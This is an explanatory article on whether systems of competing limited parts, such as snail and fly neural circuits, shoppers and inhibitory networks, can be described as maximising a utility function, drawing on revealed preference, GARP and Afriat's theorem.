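# Can a limited system of competing sub-agents be modelled as maximising a utility function?

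## What does it mean to say that a system maximises a utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each option, so that an observer can describe a system as choosing the option with the highest number. Economists use utility functions to describe shoppers and firms, biologists use them to describe foraging animals, and decision theorists use them to define consistent choice. This description treats the system as a single chooser that ranks options on one scale. But brains, ant colonies, markets and trained neural networks all consist of many limited parts that often favour different options. Whether a single utility function can still describe the whole system depends on what we mean by saying that the system maximises it.

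The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* is a small test case. It feeds with rhythmic bites and pulls in its body when touched, for example by a predator. Pirger, Crossley and colleagues (2014), in *Interneuronal Mechanism for Tinbergen’s Hierarchical Model of Behavioral Choice*, starved sixteen snails for two days, gave them sugar solution to make them feed, and then touched them with a stiff hair. The snails pulled in and, on average, took about three fewer bites in the 20 seconds after the touch than in the 20 seconds before. The researchers traced this to a link between two separate circuits. Touch excites a neuron called PeD12, which drives withdrawal and also excites a second neuron, PlB, which shuts feeding down. When they kept PeD12 silent, touch interrupted feeding much less. They found no connection from PlB back to PeD12.

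The snail's wiring suggests that it has two goals, food and safety, with a fixed rule about which wins. Its behaviour fits the single goal of staying alive just as well, since a missed meal threatens survival less than an attack does. *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour* describes economic models of this kind, with support from field studies, in which an animal flees only when staying would be worse for it than fleeing. Hunger changes that balance. Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), in *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, put an electric shock zone between fruit flies and a yeast-based food. At 75 volts, about 70% of flies that had gone a day without eating reached the food within five minutes, but few well-fed flies did. When there was no food to smell, hungry flies stayed back like the fed ones.

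### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparison between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines strict preference and indifference using one relation, "at least as preferable as". A chooser strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as preferable as B but B is not at least as preferable as A, and is indifferent if each is at least as preferable as the other. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice, while many economists take it to be only a pattern in the choices. Only the second reading can apply to a snail.

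Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. On the thin reading, completeness is almost guaranteed, since the animal will end up doing one thing or the other. It is much less obvious for judgements. Someone may be unable to say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. If they don't consider the two equally good either, decision theorists call their preferences incomplete.

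Suppose a snail can hide, graze or move on, and that it prefers hiding to grazing, grazing to moving on, and hiding to moving on. We can number each option by counting how many options rank no higher than it, including itself. Hiding gets 3, grazing 2 and moving on 1. This method works for any finite list with a complete and transitive ranking. If A ranks at least as high as B, then by transitivity every option counted for B is also counted for A, so A's number is at least as high as B's. If A is strictly preferred to B, A's number is higher because A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not.

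If we reverse one preference, so that the snail prefers hiding to grazing, grazing to moving on, and moving on to hiding, no utility function can represent its preferences. The function would have to satisfy $u(\text{hide}) > u(\text{graze}) > u(\text{move on}) > u(\text{hide})$, which would make $u(\text{hide})$ greater than itself. A utility function also can't represent a chooser that leaves a pair of options unranked, because giving each option a number either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally.

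Cyclic preferences can also do practical harm. Decision theorists illustrate this with the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Someone who holds A, and prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. That person ends up with A again and less money.

The guarantee that numbers can represent preferences holds for finite lists of options, but an absolute priority like the snail's can break it when options vary continuously. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on how economists model choice, gives the example of Helen, who ranks cars by fuel efficiency and considers acceleration only to break ties. Each level of efficiency would need its own stretch of the number line to separate the slow cars from the fast ones at that level, but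 there are more levels on a continuous scale than separate stretches on the line. A snail that put even the slightest reduction in danger ahead of any amount of food would raise the same difficulty. Pirger and colleagues compared touch with no touch, so their snails do not raise it.

### Ordinal and expected utility

The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show only the order of the snail's preferences, so 900, 2 and 1 would describe the same snail. This is ordinal utility, and it is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one gamble gives equal chances of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives equal chances of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Ordinal utility permits renumbering the top option from 5 to 10, but the averages then become 3 and 5, which favours the second.

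John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the missing structure in 1944 by looking at preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must be 3/4. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, with each prize weighted by its probability:

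$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k)$$

Their theorem states that preferences over lotteries fit this formula exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the chooser can rank any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the ranking carries over from A to B to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

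The resulting numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally have utilities of 1, 4 and 5. Because each chooser's zero and unit are arbitrary, the theorem gives no common scale for comparing one chooser's utilities with another's. This limit matters when the choosers are parts of the same system.

Many people make choices that violate independence. Given a choice between 2,400 dollars for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, many take the certain sum. Given a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 dollars and a 33% chance of 2,500, many of the same people take the chance of 2,500. The economist Maurice Allais introduced such choices in the 1950s. The two problems differ only in a 66% chance that pays 2,400 dollars under either option in the first and nothing under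 either option in the second, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain sum to prefer the 34% chance of 2,400 as well. No assignment of utilities to the prizes makes both of the common choices maximise expected utility. The ranking of the four lotteries may still be complete and transitive, in which case an ordinal utility function represents it. A person can therefore maximise utility in the ordinal sense without maximising expected utility.

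### Fitting, computing and serving

Saying that a system maximises a utility function can mean three quite different things. The weakest is that its choices match those of a utility maximiser, whatever process produces them. Such a system is called an as-if maximiser. The economist Milton Friedman defended models of this type in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes that calling someone an as-if maximiser concedes that he does not actually maximise. For choices made on a budget, economists can test exactly whether they fit a utility function by using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP).

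A utility function can fit a system's choices without telling us anything about the system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that a function that gives every option the same number fits any behaviour, because every choice is then a best choice. An observer can also remove a misfit by redescribing the options. If Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, an observer can remove the cycle by treating "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as separate options. Some redescription is legitimate. To fit one function to both fed and hungry flies, an observer has to count crossing the shock zone hungry and crossing it fed as different options, which seems fair, since a meal does more for a hungry fly. The philosopher John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational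 to prefer one of them. This stops an observer from splitting options just to remove a cycle, but it requires a prior view of what is rational.

The claim that a system computes a utility function is much stronger. It means that some quantity inside the system tracks the worth of each option and some process acts on the largest. It is easy to imply this when describing behaviour. *Decision Making and Behavioral Choice during Predator Avoidance*, a paper on the trade-off between eating and being eaten, says that choosing well "requires careful calculation of costs and benefits". But in the snail circuit that Pirger and colleagues traced, touch starts one behaviour and stops the other through the same neuron, so no comparison of food with safety has to take place. The fly comes closer to weighing its options. Hunger strengthens the response of certain neurons to the smell of food, and those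 neurons dampen others that drive avoidance of shock. Still, one signal can dampen another without food and shock each having a number on a common scale. The textbook chapter warns against a related mistake, which is using utility to explain a choice. Utility marks an option's place in a ranking, so "it chose the banana because the banana had more utility" explains nothing.

Finally, someone may mean that evolution or a designer shaped the system to serve a utility function, such as number of offspring or fuel saved. A system can serve a function in this sense without making choices that fit any utility function, and the reverse is also possible. A snail that always ranked grazing above hiding, for example, would have consistent preferences but would not live long. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, endorse the conclusion of the biologist Alex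 Kacelnik and his colleagues that the consistency axioms of economics are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour in animals. One example is animals that sensibly experiment with actions that yield less energy in the short term. An animal's current options can also indicate which options will soon appear or disappear, and an animal that uses this information to maximise its food over time may choose in cycles.

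### Limited choosers and divided minds

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon set out to replace "economic man", who can calculate everything, with a chooser who has limited knowledge and computing power. He later called this programme bounded rationality. Such a chooser takes the first option that meets a threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level. For example, a house seller settles on 15,000 dollars and takes the first offer above it. In two chess positions that Simon tried, looking for a good move instead of the best one reduced about 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than 100 worth examining. Where an option has several aspects, as a job has salary, climate and prestige, the chooser sets a threshold for each, because organisms generally lack weights for trading one against another. On this account organisms don't compute a utility function,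 but their choices can still fit one. Many economists therefore treat boundedly rational agents as maximisers, once the model includes their constraints. The house seller maximises a function with two values, acceptable and unacceptable. This function fits the seller's choices only loosely, since it gives offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars the same value, and the seller takes whichever arrives first.

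Simon observed that a person with several values and a group with several members pose the same formal problem, since in each case the pay-off is a list of numbers with no agreed way to combine them. Plato had compared the mind to a group in the *Republic*, in the fourth century BC, when he divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite and matched them to the classes of a city. He argued that one thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time, so when a thirsty man wants to drink but holds back, one part of him must be urging him to drink and another must be restraining him. But the man's refusal alone cannot establish that he has two parts, because a single weighing of thirst against harm would also make him refuse.

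Plato's parts are rather like small people, and reason at least can deliberate. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, instead described minds as made of many small processes, each too simple to have a mind of its own. When a child plays with blocks, one process builds towers and another knocks them down. Both work under a larger process for play, which competes with processes for eating and sleeping. Minsky proposed that while the building and wrecking processes are deadlocked, play weakens relative to its rivals, and the child leaves to eat. This is a committee model, which describes one decision-maker as several sub-agents joined by a rule such as voting, veto, bidding or bargaining.

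A sub-agent is a part of a larger system that an observer can describe, on its own, as pushing for certain outcomes, whether or not it represents any goal. The snail's withdrawal circuit qualifies even if nothing in it represents a predator. Jørgensen and colleagues set a stricter standard for agents in general. For every way the rest of the system might work, the part must respond as a rational chooser with a given utility function would, and its behaviour must differ between at least two of those ways. A reflex that fires in the same way whether or not it protects the animal would fail this standard. The looser definition includes reflexes, which suits simple nervous systems, but calling a part a sub-agent in this sense conveys little until someone specifies which outcomes it pushes for.

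A system can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse actor–critic learning, a way of training software by reward that uses two components. The actor picks the actions that the critic predicts will score well, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards it receives. Together they effectively maximise the reward, although neither component does so on its own.

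## How does an observer infer a utility function from choices?

An observer who cannot look inside a system can still infer its preferences from what it chose when other options were available. This method is called revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the older theory of utility started from preferences and derived choices from them, while revealed preference starts from choices and treats a preference ranking as a formal summary of them. Economists developed the method to study shoppers, because prices and budgets show what else a shopper could have bought.

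### From pairs of purchases to cycles

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory of demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed replacing that concept with a condition on purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she should never buy the second bundle when she could have afforded the first. Economists now call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. Samuelson soon wrote, in a passage that Wong quotes, that a theory built on this foundation "included all the elements of the previous analysis".

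The weak axiom compares two purchases at a time, so it misses longer cycles. Suppose a shopper spends 2 coins on each of three market days and buys one kilogram of grain each time, at these prices per kilogram:

| Day | Barley | Oats | Rye | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | barley |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | oats |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | rye |

A shopper bought barley on Monday when oats were cheaper, oats on Tuesday when rye was cheaper, and rye on Wednesday when barley was cheaper. Her purchases therefore imply that she prefers barley to oats, oats to rye, and rye to barley. Yet no two of the purchases conflict. On Tuesday, for example, a kilogram of barley cost more than she spent, so buying oats did not contradict her choice of barley on Monday.

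Hendrik Houthakker dealt with such cases in 1950 by ruling out cycles of any length. Such cases need more than two goods. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) reports that with two goods, any set of purchases that passes the pairwise check also has no longer cycles.

Houthakker's theory concerned a shopper's response to every possible set of prices, but an observer sees only a finite list of purchases. *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964; journal publication 1967) showed how to build a utility function from such a list, although Samuelson had set out to do without utility. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test purchases for consistency, recover the preferences behind them and forecast new purchases without assuming a particular formula for utility.

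### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose an observer records, on each occasion $t$, the prices $p^t$ and the bundle $x^t$ that the system bought. The cost of a bundle $y$ at those prices is $p^t \cdot y$, the sum of each price times its quantity. If $y$ cost no more than $x^t$, the purchase reveals that the system likes $x^t$ at least as much as $y$, written $x^t\,R\,y$. If $y$ cost strictly less, the purchase reveals a strict preference, written $x^t\,P\,y$, because the system could have bought $y$ plus a little more of everything and still chose $x^t$.

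GARP forbids any chain of purchases that loops back on itself with a strict preference:

$$x^1\,R\,x^2\,R\,\cdots\,R\,x^K \quad \text{and} \quad x^K\,P\,x^1$$

A loop made only of ties is harmless, because a system that is indifferent between two bundles may buy either.

By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that rises with quantity fits it. Requiring utility to rise with quantity rules out the constant function, which would fit any purchases. To see why a system with such a utility function must satisfy GARP, suppose its purchases violated it. Utility can't rise at any step from $x^1$ to $x^K$, so $x^1$ has at least as much utility as $x^K$. But the last comparison gives $x^K$ strictly more utility than $x^1$, a contradiction.

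The converse is more surprising. To show that any list that passes has a utility function, Afriat looked for a number $u^t$ and a positive number $\lambda^t$ for each purchase, such that for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$:

$$u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$$

Here $u^t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $t$, and $\lambda^t$ converts money into utility on that occasion. Each of these Afriat inequalities puts a ceiling on the utility of one bundle, given by the utility of another plus the converted difference in cost. GARP guarantees that suitable numbers exist, and a computer can find them by linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of inequalities. The utility of any bundle $x$, whether or not the system ever bought it, is then its lowest ceiling:

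$$U(x) = \min_t \left\{ u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \right\}$$

According to $U$, the system always bought the best bundle it could afford. For the bundle bought on occasion $t$, the ceiling from that occasion is exactly $u^t$, and the inequalities ensure that its other ceilings are at least $u^t$, so its utility is $u^t$. Any other bundle the system could have afforded on that occasion costs no more, so its ceiling from that occasion, and therefore its utility, is at most $u^t$.

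The function Afriat constructs is also always concave, which implies that an even mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either one. A finite list of purchases of this kind cannot show that a system prefers extremes to mixtures, because purchases that suggest this preference also fit a concave function.

### A consistent system

Suppose there are two goods, and a system has 8 coins to spend on each of two occasions. At prices $(1,2)$ it buys $(4,2)$, meaning four units of the first good and two of the second. At prices $(2,1)$ it buys $(2,4)$. Each bundle would have cost 10 at the other prices, so the system could never have bought the one it passed over. Neither purchase reveals anything about the other bundle, and GARP holds. Setting both utilities to 0 and both conversion rates to 1 satisfies the Afriat inequalities, since they require only that $0 \le 2$. The resulting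 function is

$$u(x) = \min(p^1 \cdot x - 8,\; p^2 \cdot x - 8)$$

Both purchased bundles score 0. Any bundle the system could have afforded on either occasion costs at most 8 at that occasion's prices, so it scores 0 or less.

A third purchase shows how the method ranks bundles. Suppose the system also buys $(4,4)$ at prices $(1,1)$, again for 8 coins. Both earlier bundles would have cost 6, so this purchase reveals that the system strictly prefers $(4,4)$ to each of them. The proof that Dziewulski and colleagues give starts with the bundles at the top of the revealed ranking and works down. Here $(4,4)$ gets 0 and the other two get −2, because each costs 2 coins less. With $p^3 = (1,1)$, the new function is

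$$u(x) = \min(p^3 \cdot x - 8,\; p^1 \cdot x - 10,\; p^2 \cdot x - 10)$$

An observer can also use this method to forecast purchases. Suppose that after the first two purchases, the system has 6 coins to spend at prices $(1,1)$, so it can afford both $(4,2)$ and $(2,4)$. If it bought $(5,1)$ instead, it would reveal that it likes $(5,1)$ at least as much as $(4,2)$. But $(5,1)$ would have cost only 7 on the first occasion, when the system spent 8 on $(4,2)$, so the purchases would violate GARP. The same reasoning rules out fewer than two units of either good, so a system that stays consistent and spends all its money must buy between two and four units of each. The observer can make this forecast without a formula for the system's utility, but must assume that the system's preferences have not changed since the first two purchases.

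### An inconsistent system

Now suppose the system buys $(2,3)$ when prices are $(1,2)$, and buys $(3,2)$ when prices are $(2,1)$. It spends 8 coins each time, but the other bundle would have cost 7. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for $(2,3)$ over $(3,2)$, and the second reveals the opposite. No utility function that rises with quantity can fit both purchases.

GARP itself gives only a pass or a fail. In 1973 Afriat proposed a measure of how badly a system fails, which economists call Afriat's efficiency index. The idea is to ignore a revealed preference when the other bundle was only slightly cheaper. An observer picks a fraction $e$ and counts $x^t$ as preferred to $y$ only if $y$ cost at most $e$ times what the system spent:

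$$p^t \cdot y \le e\,(p^t \cdot x^t)$$

The preference counts as strict if the cost of $y$ was below that limit. The index is the largest $e$ at which the cycles disappear (more precisely, the supremum of such values). In the example, the limit is $8e$ and the other bundle always cost 7. When $e$ is above 7/8, the limit is above 7 and both preferences stay strict. At 7/8 the limit is 7, so the two preferences become ties, the purchases pass, and the index is 7/8.

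A utility function can still fit these purchases approximately. One such function assigns each bundle the lower of its costs at the two sets of prices. Both $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$ then have utility 7, and no bundle that cost 7 or less on an occasion has higher utility than the one bought. But at prices $(1,2)$ the system could have spent its 8 coins on $(3,2.5)$, which has utility 8. By this function, the system could have done just as well with seven-eighths of its money.

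Someone who traded at both sets of prices could collect the money the system wastes. The trader would buy $(3,2)$ for 7 coins when prices are $(1,2)$ and sell it to the system for 8 when prices are $(2,1)$. At those second prices, the trader would also buy $(2,3)$ for 7, and would sell it to the system for 8 when the first prices return. Over a full round, the trader would make 2 coins from the 16 that the system spends. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) describes a measure of inconsistency based on this kind of profit. Other economists introduced the measure and named it after the money pump.

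An observer can't tell from an index below 1 what went wrong. The system may have made a mistake, or its preferences may have shifted between occasions, as a fly's do when it gets hungry. Dziewulski and colleagues add that the system may be unable to tell similar bundles apart. This would be a form of bounded rationality, and a system with this limit could still have a stable goal.

When goods come only in whole units, a shopper can violate GARP even though a utility function fits her choices. Suppose she has 3 coins. At prices $(3,2)$ she buys one unit of the first good, and at prices $(2,3)$ she buys one unit of the second. She violates GARP because she chooses the more expensive good each time. But a utility function that counts units fits both purchases, because she could afford only one unit either way. She could have saved a coin by buying the cheaper good, but in this example she had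 nothing to spend it on. Dziewulski and colleagues report that GARP becomes a fair test again if the shopper also spends her leftover money on something divisible, even if the observer never sees that purchase. This problem matters for any system that chooses between whole objects, such as nests.

### What a pass leaves open

If a system's purchases satisfy GARP, researchers "lose nothing by using standard economic models to analyze behavior", according to *GARP for Kids*, a paper on an experiment with children. The system is then an as-if maximiser as far as those purchases go. But other utility functions may fit the same purchases. In the consistent example, the purchases of $(4,2)$ and $(2,4)$ also fit a function that multiplies the two quantities. The two functions differ in how they rank bundles that the system never had the chance to buy. Afriat's function ranks $(7,1)$ above $(4,2)$,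 with scores of 1 and 0, while the product ranks it below, with scores of 7 and 8.

A system in which no part multiplies or compares anything could make the same purchases. Suppose two sub-agents each control half the budget, and one spends all 4 of its coins on the first good while the other spends all 4 on the second. At prices $(1,2)$ they buy $(4,2)$ between them, and at prices $(2,1)$ they buy $(2,4)$. Their purchases would also match the product function at any other prices, because a shopper who maximises the product of two quantities always spends half her money on each. So passing the test is no evidence that a system has only one goal.

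The method also doesn't recover the strength of a preference. The inferred utility function is ordinal, so in the example with three purchases, the gap of 2 between $(4,4)$ and the other bundles shows only which ranks higher. For the same reason, passing GARP doesn't show that a system handles risk sensibly. Dziewulski and colleagues imagine a buyer who bets on two equally likely events. A ticket that pays 1 coin if the first event happens costs 2 coins, and one that pays 1 coin if the second happens costs 1 coin. The buyer spends 2 coins on one ticket for the first event, although the same money would have bought two tickets for the second and an equal chance of winning twice as much. A single purchase can't form a cycle, so GARP holds. But no utility function that favours a larger prize at the same odds fits the purchase. To detect this kind of mistake, an observer needs a stricter version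 of the test that also requires the buyer to prefer better gambles.

Passing may also mean very little if the test was easy. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured a test's difficulty by how often a random chooser would fail it. Researchers estimate this by simulating many shoppers who spend their whole budget at random and counting the share who violate GARP (R Documentation, *bronars*, a software manual page). With only two budgets, we can calculate this share by hand.

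In the two budgets from the examples, a shopper who spends all 8 coins at prices $(1,2)$ can buy from zero to eight units of the first good. Her purchase would also have been affordable at prices $(2,1)$, with money to spare, only if it contains less than 8/3 units of the first good. If she chooses uniformly at random along the budget line, the chance of this is 1/3. By symmetry, the chance that her purchase at prices $(2,1)$ would have been affordable with money to spare at prices $(1,2)$ is also 1/3. She violates GARP only if both happen, which has a chance of 1/9, so eight out of nine random shoppers would pass. If the observer also forgives waste of up to an eighth of the budget, the chance of catching a random shopper drops to 1/16.

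A pair of budgets has no power to test consistency if one contains everything in the other and more, because a shopper who spends all her money on both occasions can't contradict herself. Andreoni and colleagues note that tests on yearly household spending can be weak because incomes grow while relative prices stay fairly steady, which tends to put one year's budget inside the next. A good test uses budgets that cross, preferably near the bundles that people tend to choose. For instance, after purchases of $(4,2)$ and $(2,4)$, the budget of 6 coins at prices $(1,1)$ is a much stronger test, because a random choice on it would keep the record consistent only a third of the time.

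Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, assume that a consumer behaves randomly, and accept that she roughly maximises utility only if her purchases are too consistent for that assumption to be plausible. Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, considers consumers who spend only part of their money at random. Both approaches improve on a bare pass or fail, but randomness is only one alternative to maximising. The two sub-agents with separate budgets do not behave randomly, and they would pass every test of this kind, however many budgets the observer tried.

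### Can choice and preference come apart?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that even consistent choices can mislead an observer about preferences. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he used the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose each prisoner cares only about his own sentence, but both follow a moral code that forbids betrayal. They stay silent, and an observer who infers preferences from choices will wrongly conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, because the choices reflect the code as well as the preferences. In *Rational fools*, Sen criticised defining people as seekers of their own utility, which makes any consistent person count as an egoist.

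Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011, first circulated in 2005). They mainly criticised neuroeconomics, which uses evidence about the brain to test economic models, but their argument also answers Sen. They hold that economic data can at best show what someone wants, or has chosen, in a particular situation. On this view, the silent prisoner prefers silence in his situation, and his reasons are not part of the economic model. If he would confess when nobody could find out, the observer should also record that as a separate choice in a different situation.

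*"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), a post on the blog Noahpinion by a critic of the essay, quotes its core argument. A new theory based on brain scans either predicts new behaviour, which economists can test by watching choices, or is an empty change, because "the testable implications of a theory are its content". In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of lecture slides, Pesendorfer applied this argument to a theory by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people judge an option partly by its gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is the option they end up choosing. Pesendorfer's slides include a theorem that the theory allows exactly the choices that fit some complete set of pairwise comparisons, transitive or not. Judged by choices alone, the theory's account of gains and losses therefore amounts to dropping transitivity.

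The argument is sound as a defence of as-if models. Economists who claim only that a utility function fits someone's choices have made no claim about her brain, so brain scans can't refute them. Econlib (2006), an economics website, granted this point, noting that nobody can disprove a theorem about prime numbers by studying cats. But the argument doesn't show that choices are the only evidence worth having. Noahpinion gives an example from finance. Share prices depend on investors' attitudes to risk and on their expectations, and prices alone can't separate the two. Surveys of expectations might, and if they also helped to predict prices, they would be useful even to someone who cared only about behaviour. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure can reveal some of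 its content.

While both sub-agents have money left in their separate budgets, an observer who knows only the product function can predict every purchase. If someone takes away the second sub-agent's money, the system will stop buying the second good, although an even split of the remaining money would still maximise the product function. An observer who had examined the sub-agents and their budgets would have predicted this. Gul and Pesendorfer could fairly reply that the new purchases are also choices, and that they would reveal the error. But an observer relying on the product function would see those purchases only after making a wrong prediction.

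In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin (2016) argues that the modern form of revealed preference theory escapes part of Sen's criticism. Two of Sen's points still cause it difficulty outside consumer choice and markets. First, preferences can be incomplete. Someone who can't rank two good causes may still have to give to one of them, and an observer will record the donation as a preference. Second, agency exists at several levels. A person may choose for herself on one occasion and on behalf of her family or firm on another, and a list of her choices doesn't show whose preferences each one reveals.

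## How can a small circuit of competing parts act as if it had one goal?

Two sub-agents with separate budgets can match a single utility function without affecting each other. The parts of an animal are rarely so independent, because they share one body. A snail can't graze while withdrawn into its shell, for example, so something has to settle which part controls the body. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* discusses simulations of simple artificial creatures whose possible actions compete, with no executive to choose among them. The creatures have an overall objective, usually to avoid threats and find what they need, and the competition favours actions that serve it.

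### Finding the strongest bid

Suppose each part sends a signal, or bid, whose strength represents how much the animal would gain by letting that part act. A separate component could pick the largest bid, but the parts can also select it by inhibiting one another.

Take one part that drives feeding, with an input of $b_1 = 3$, and another that drives hiding, with an input of $b_2 = 2$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their levels of activity, which can't fall below zero, and let $w$ be the strength with which each inhibits the other. The activity of each part moves towards its own input minus the inhibition from its rival:

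$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = -x_1 + \max(0,\; b_1 - w x_2), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = -x_2 + \max(0,\; b_2 - w x_1)$$

When $w = 2$ and both parts start at zero, feeding rises faster because its input is larger, so it soon inhibits hiding more than hiding inhibits it. This widens the gap between them, which makes the inhibition still more unequal, until hiding falls to zero and feeding settles at 3. The larger bid then controls the animal, although neither part has compared the two bids.

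The outcome is different if hiding already has control. Its activity is then 2, so feeding receives $3 - 2 \times 2 = -1$ and stays inactive. Hiding keeps control despite its weaker bid, and feeding can take over only with a bid above 4. This is path dependence, meaning that the system's current choice depends on how it reached its present state. It can be useful, since an animal that switched at every small change in its inputs would waste time going back and forth. But it also means that strong mutual inhibition reliably selects the largest bid only when the parts start with similar levels of activity.

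Weaker inhibition removes this dependence on the past. With $w = 1/2$, the two parts settle at 8/3 and 2/3 from any starting point. Both stay active, but the inhibition raises the ratio of their activity from 3:2 to 4:1, which makes it easier for the muscles to follow the stronger one.

Bullo (2026), in *Biologically Plausible Computing*, a set of lecture slides, explains how networks of this type can be said to optimise something. If any two parts affect each other equally strongly, the network always moves downhill on a single function, which physicists and neuroscientists call an energy. For feeding and hiding, the energy is

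$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2\right) + w\,x_1 x_2 - b_1 x_1 - b_2 x_2$$

As long as a part is active and its input exceeds the inhibition it receives, its activity changes at the rate at which $E$ falls as that activity rises. With $w = 2$, the energy is −4.5 when feeding has won and −2 when hiding has won. Feeding is the lowest point overall, but hiding is a local minimum, so a network that starts there stays there. Bullo also gives a condition under which a network has only one resting point and reaches it from any starting state. For these two parts, the condition is $w < 1$.

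We could therefore say that the circuit maximises $-E$, even though no part contains this function and each part responds only to its own input and its rival's activity. But $E$ depends on activity levels, and food and safety affect it only through the bids. We can use $E$ to predict how the competition will settle, but not to judge whether the bids reflect what is good for the animal. If the hiding part always sent a bid of 50, the circuit would still minimise $E$, and the animal would starve.

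Many circuits also lack the symmetry that this result requires. In the snail circuit that Pirger and colleagues traced, the inhibition runs one way, from withdrawal to feeding, so Bullo's energy function does not apply to it. One-way inhibition can even prevent a circuit from settling. If three parts form a ring in which each strongly inhibits the next, they can take turns in control indefinitely. If a system keeps returning to earlier states, no function of its state can always decrease, because the function must return to its earlier values too.

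### A circuit built from its objective

Instead of starting with a circuit and looking for its energy, a modeller can start with an objective and derive a circuit that achieves it. Rossi, Centorrino and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization*, do this for an agent that already has several skills and must decide how much to use each one. They call the skills primitives. Each primitive gives a probability for every possible action in the current situation, and the agent acts on a weighted mixture of them. The weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are never negative and add up to 1. The best weights are those that minimise

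$$F(w) - \varepsilon H(w)$$

Here $F$ measures how far the agent's behaviour and its effects on the world depart from a reference description of what should happen. The reference can include a penalty for each action and outcome, in which case a lower $F$ also means a lower expected penalty. $H$ is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when the agent uses all its primitives equally, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much this evenness counts. Rossi and colleagues show that the whole expression is a form of free energy, a quantity that the brain minimises, according to several theories.

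A simplified version shows how this objective leads to competition. Suppose $F$ were just the average cost of the primitives, and treat a primitive's bid $b_i$ as its cost with the sign reversed. The best weights would then be

$$w_i = \frac{e^{b_i/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\varepsilon}}$$

This rule is called softmax. With bids of 3 and 2 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the stronger primitive gets 73% of the control and the weaker gets 27%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the stronger primitive gets more than 99.9%, so the rule gives almost all the control to the primitive with the highest bid. In the full model, each bid also depends on the current weights, because a primitive is worth less when the others already supply what it offers.

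Engineers have long used softmax to combine the outputs of specialised components, usually choosing it by hand, but in this model it follows from the objective. Rossi and colleagues prove that their circuit converges on the single best set of weights from any starting point, and that the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. The circuit has a fast module that computes how the objective changes with each weight and a slower one that applies softmax. Each component performs only local operations that real neurons might be able to perform.

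The researchers tested the model on simulated flocks, where the primitives were known social forces between neighbours, and on data from people choosing repeatedly between gambling machines with unknown pay-offs. The model reproduced several typical patterns of flocking and explained the human choices better than the established models they compared it with. The second result supports the claim that people choose as if they used this circuit, but it is weak evidence that brains contain the circuit, because other circuits could produce the same choices.

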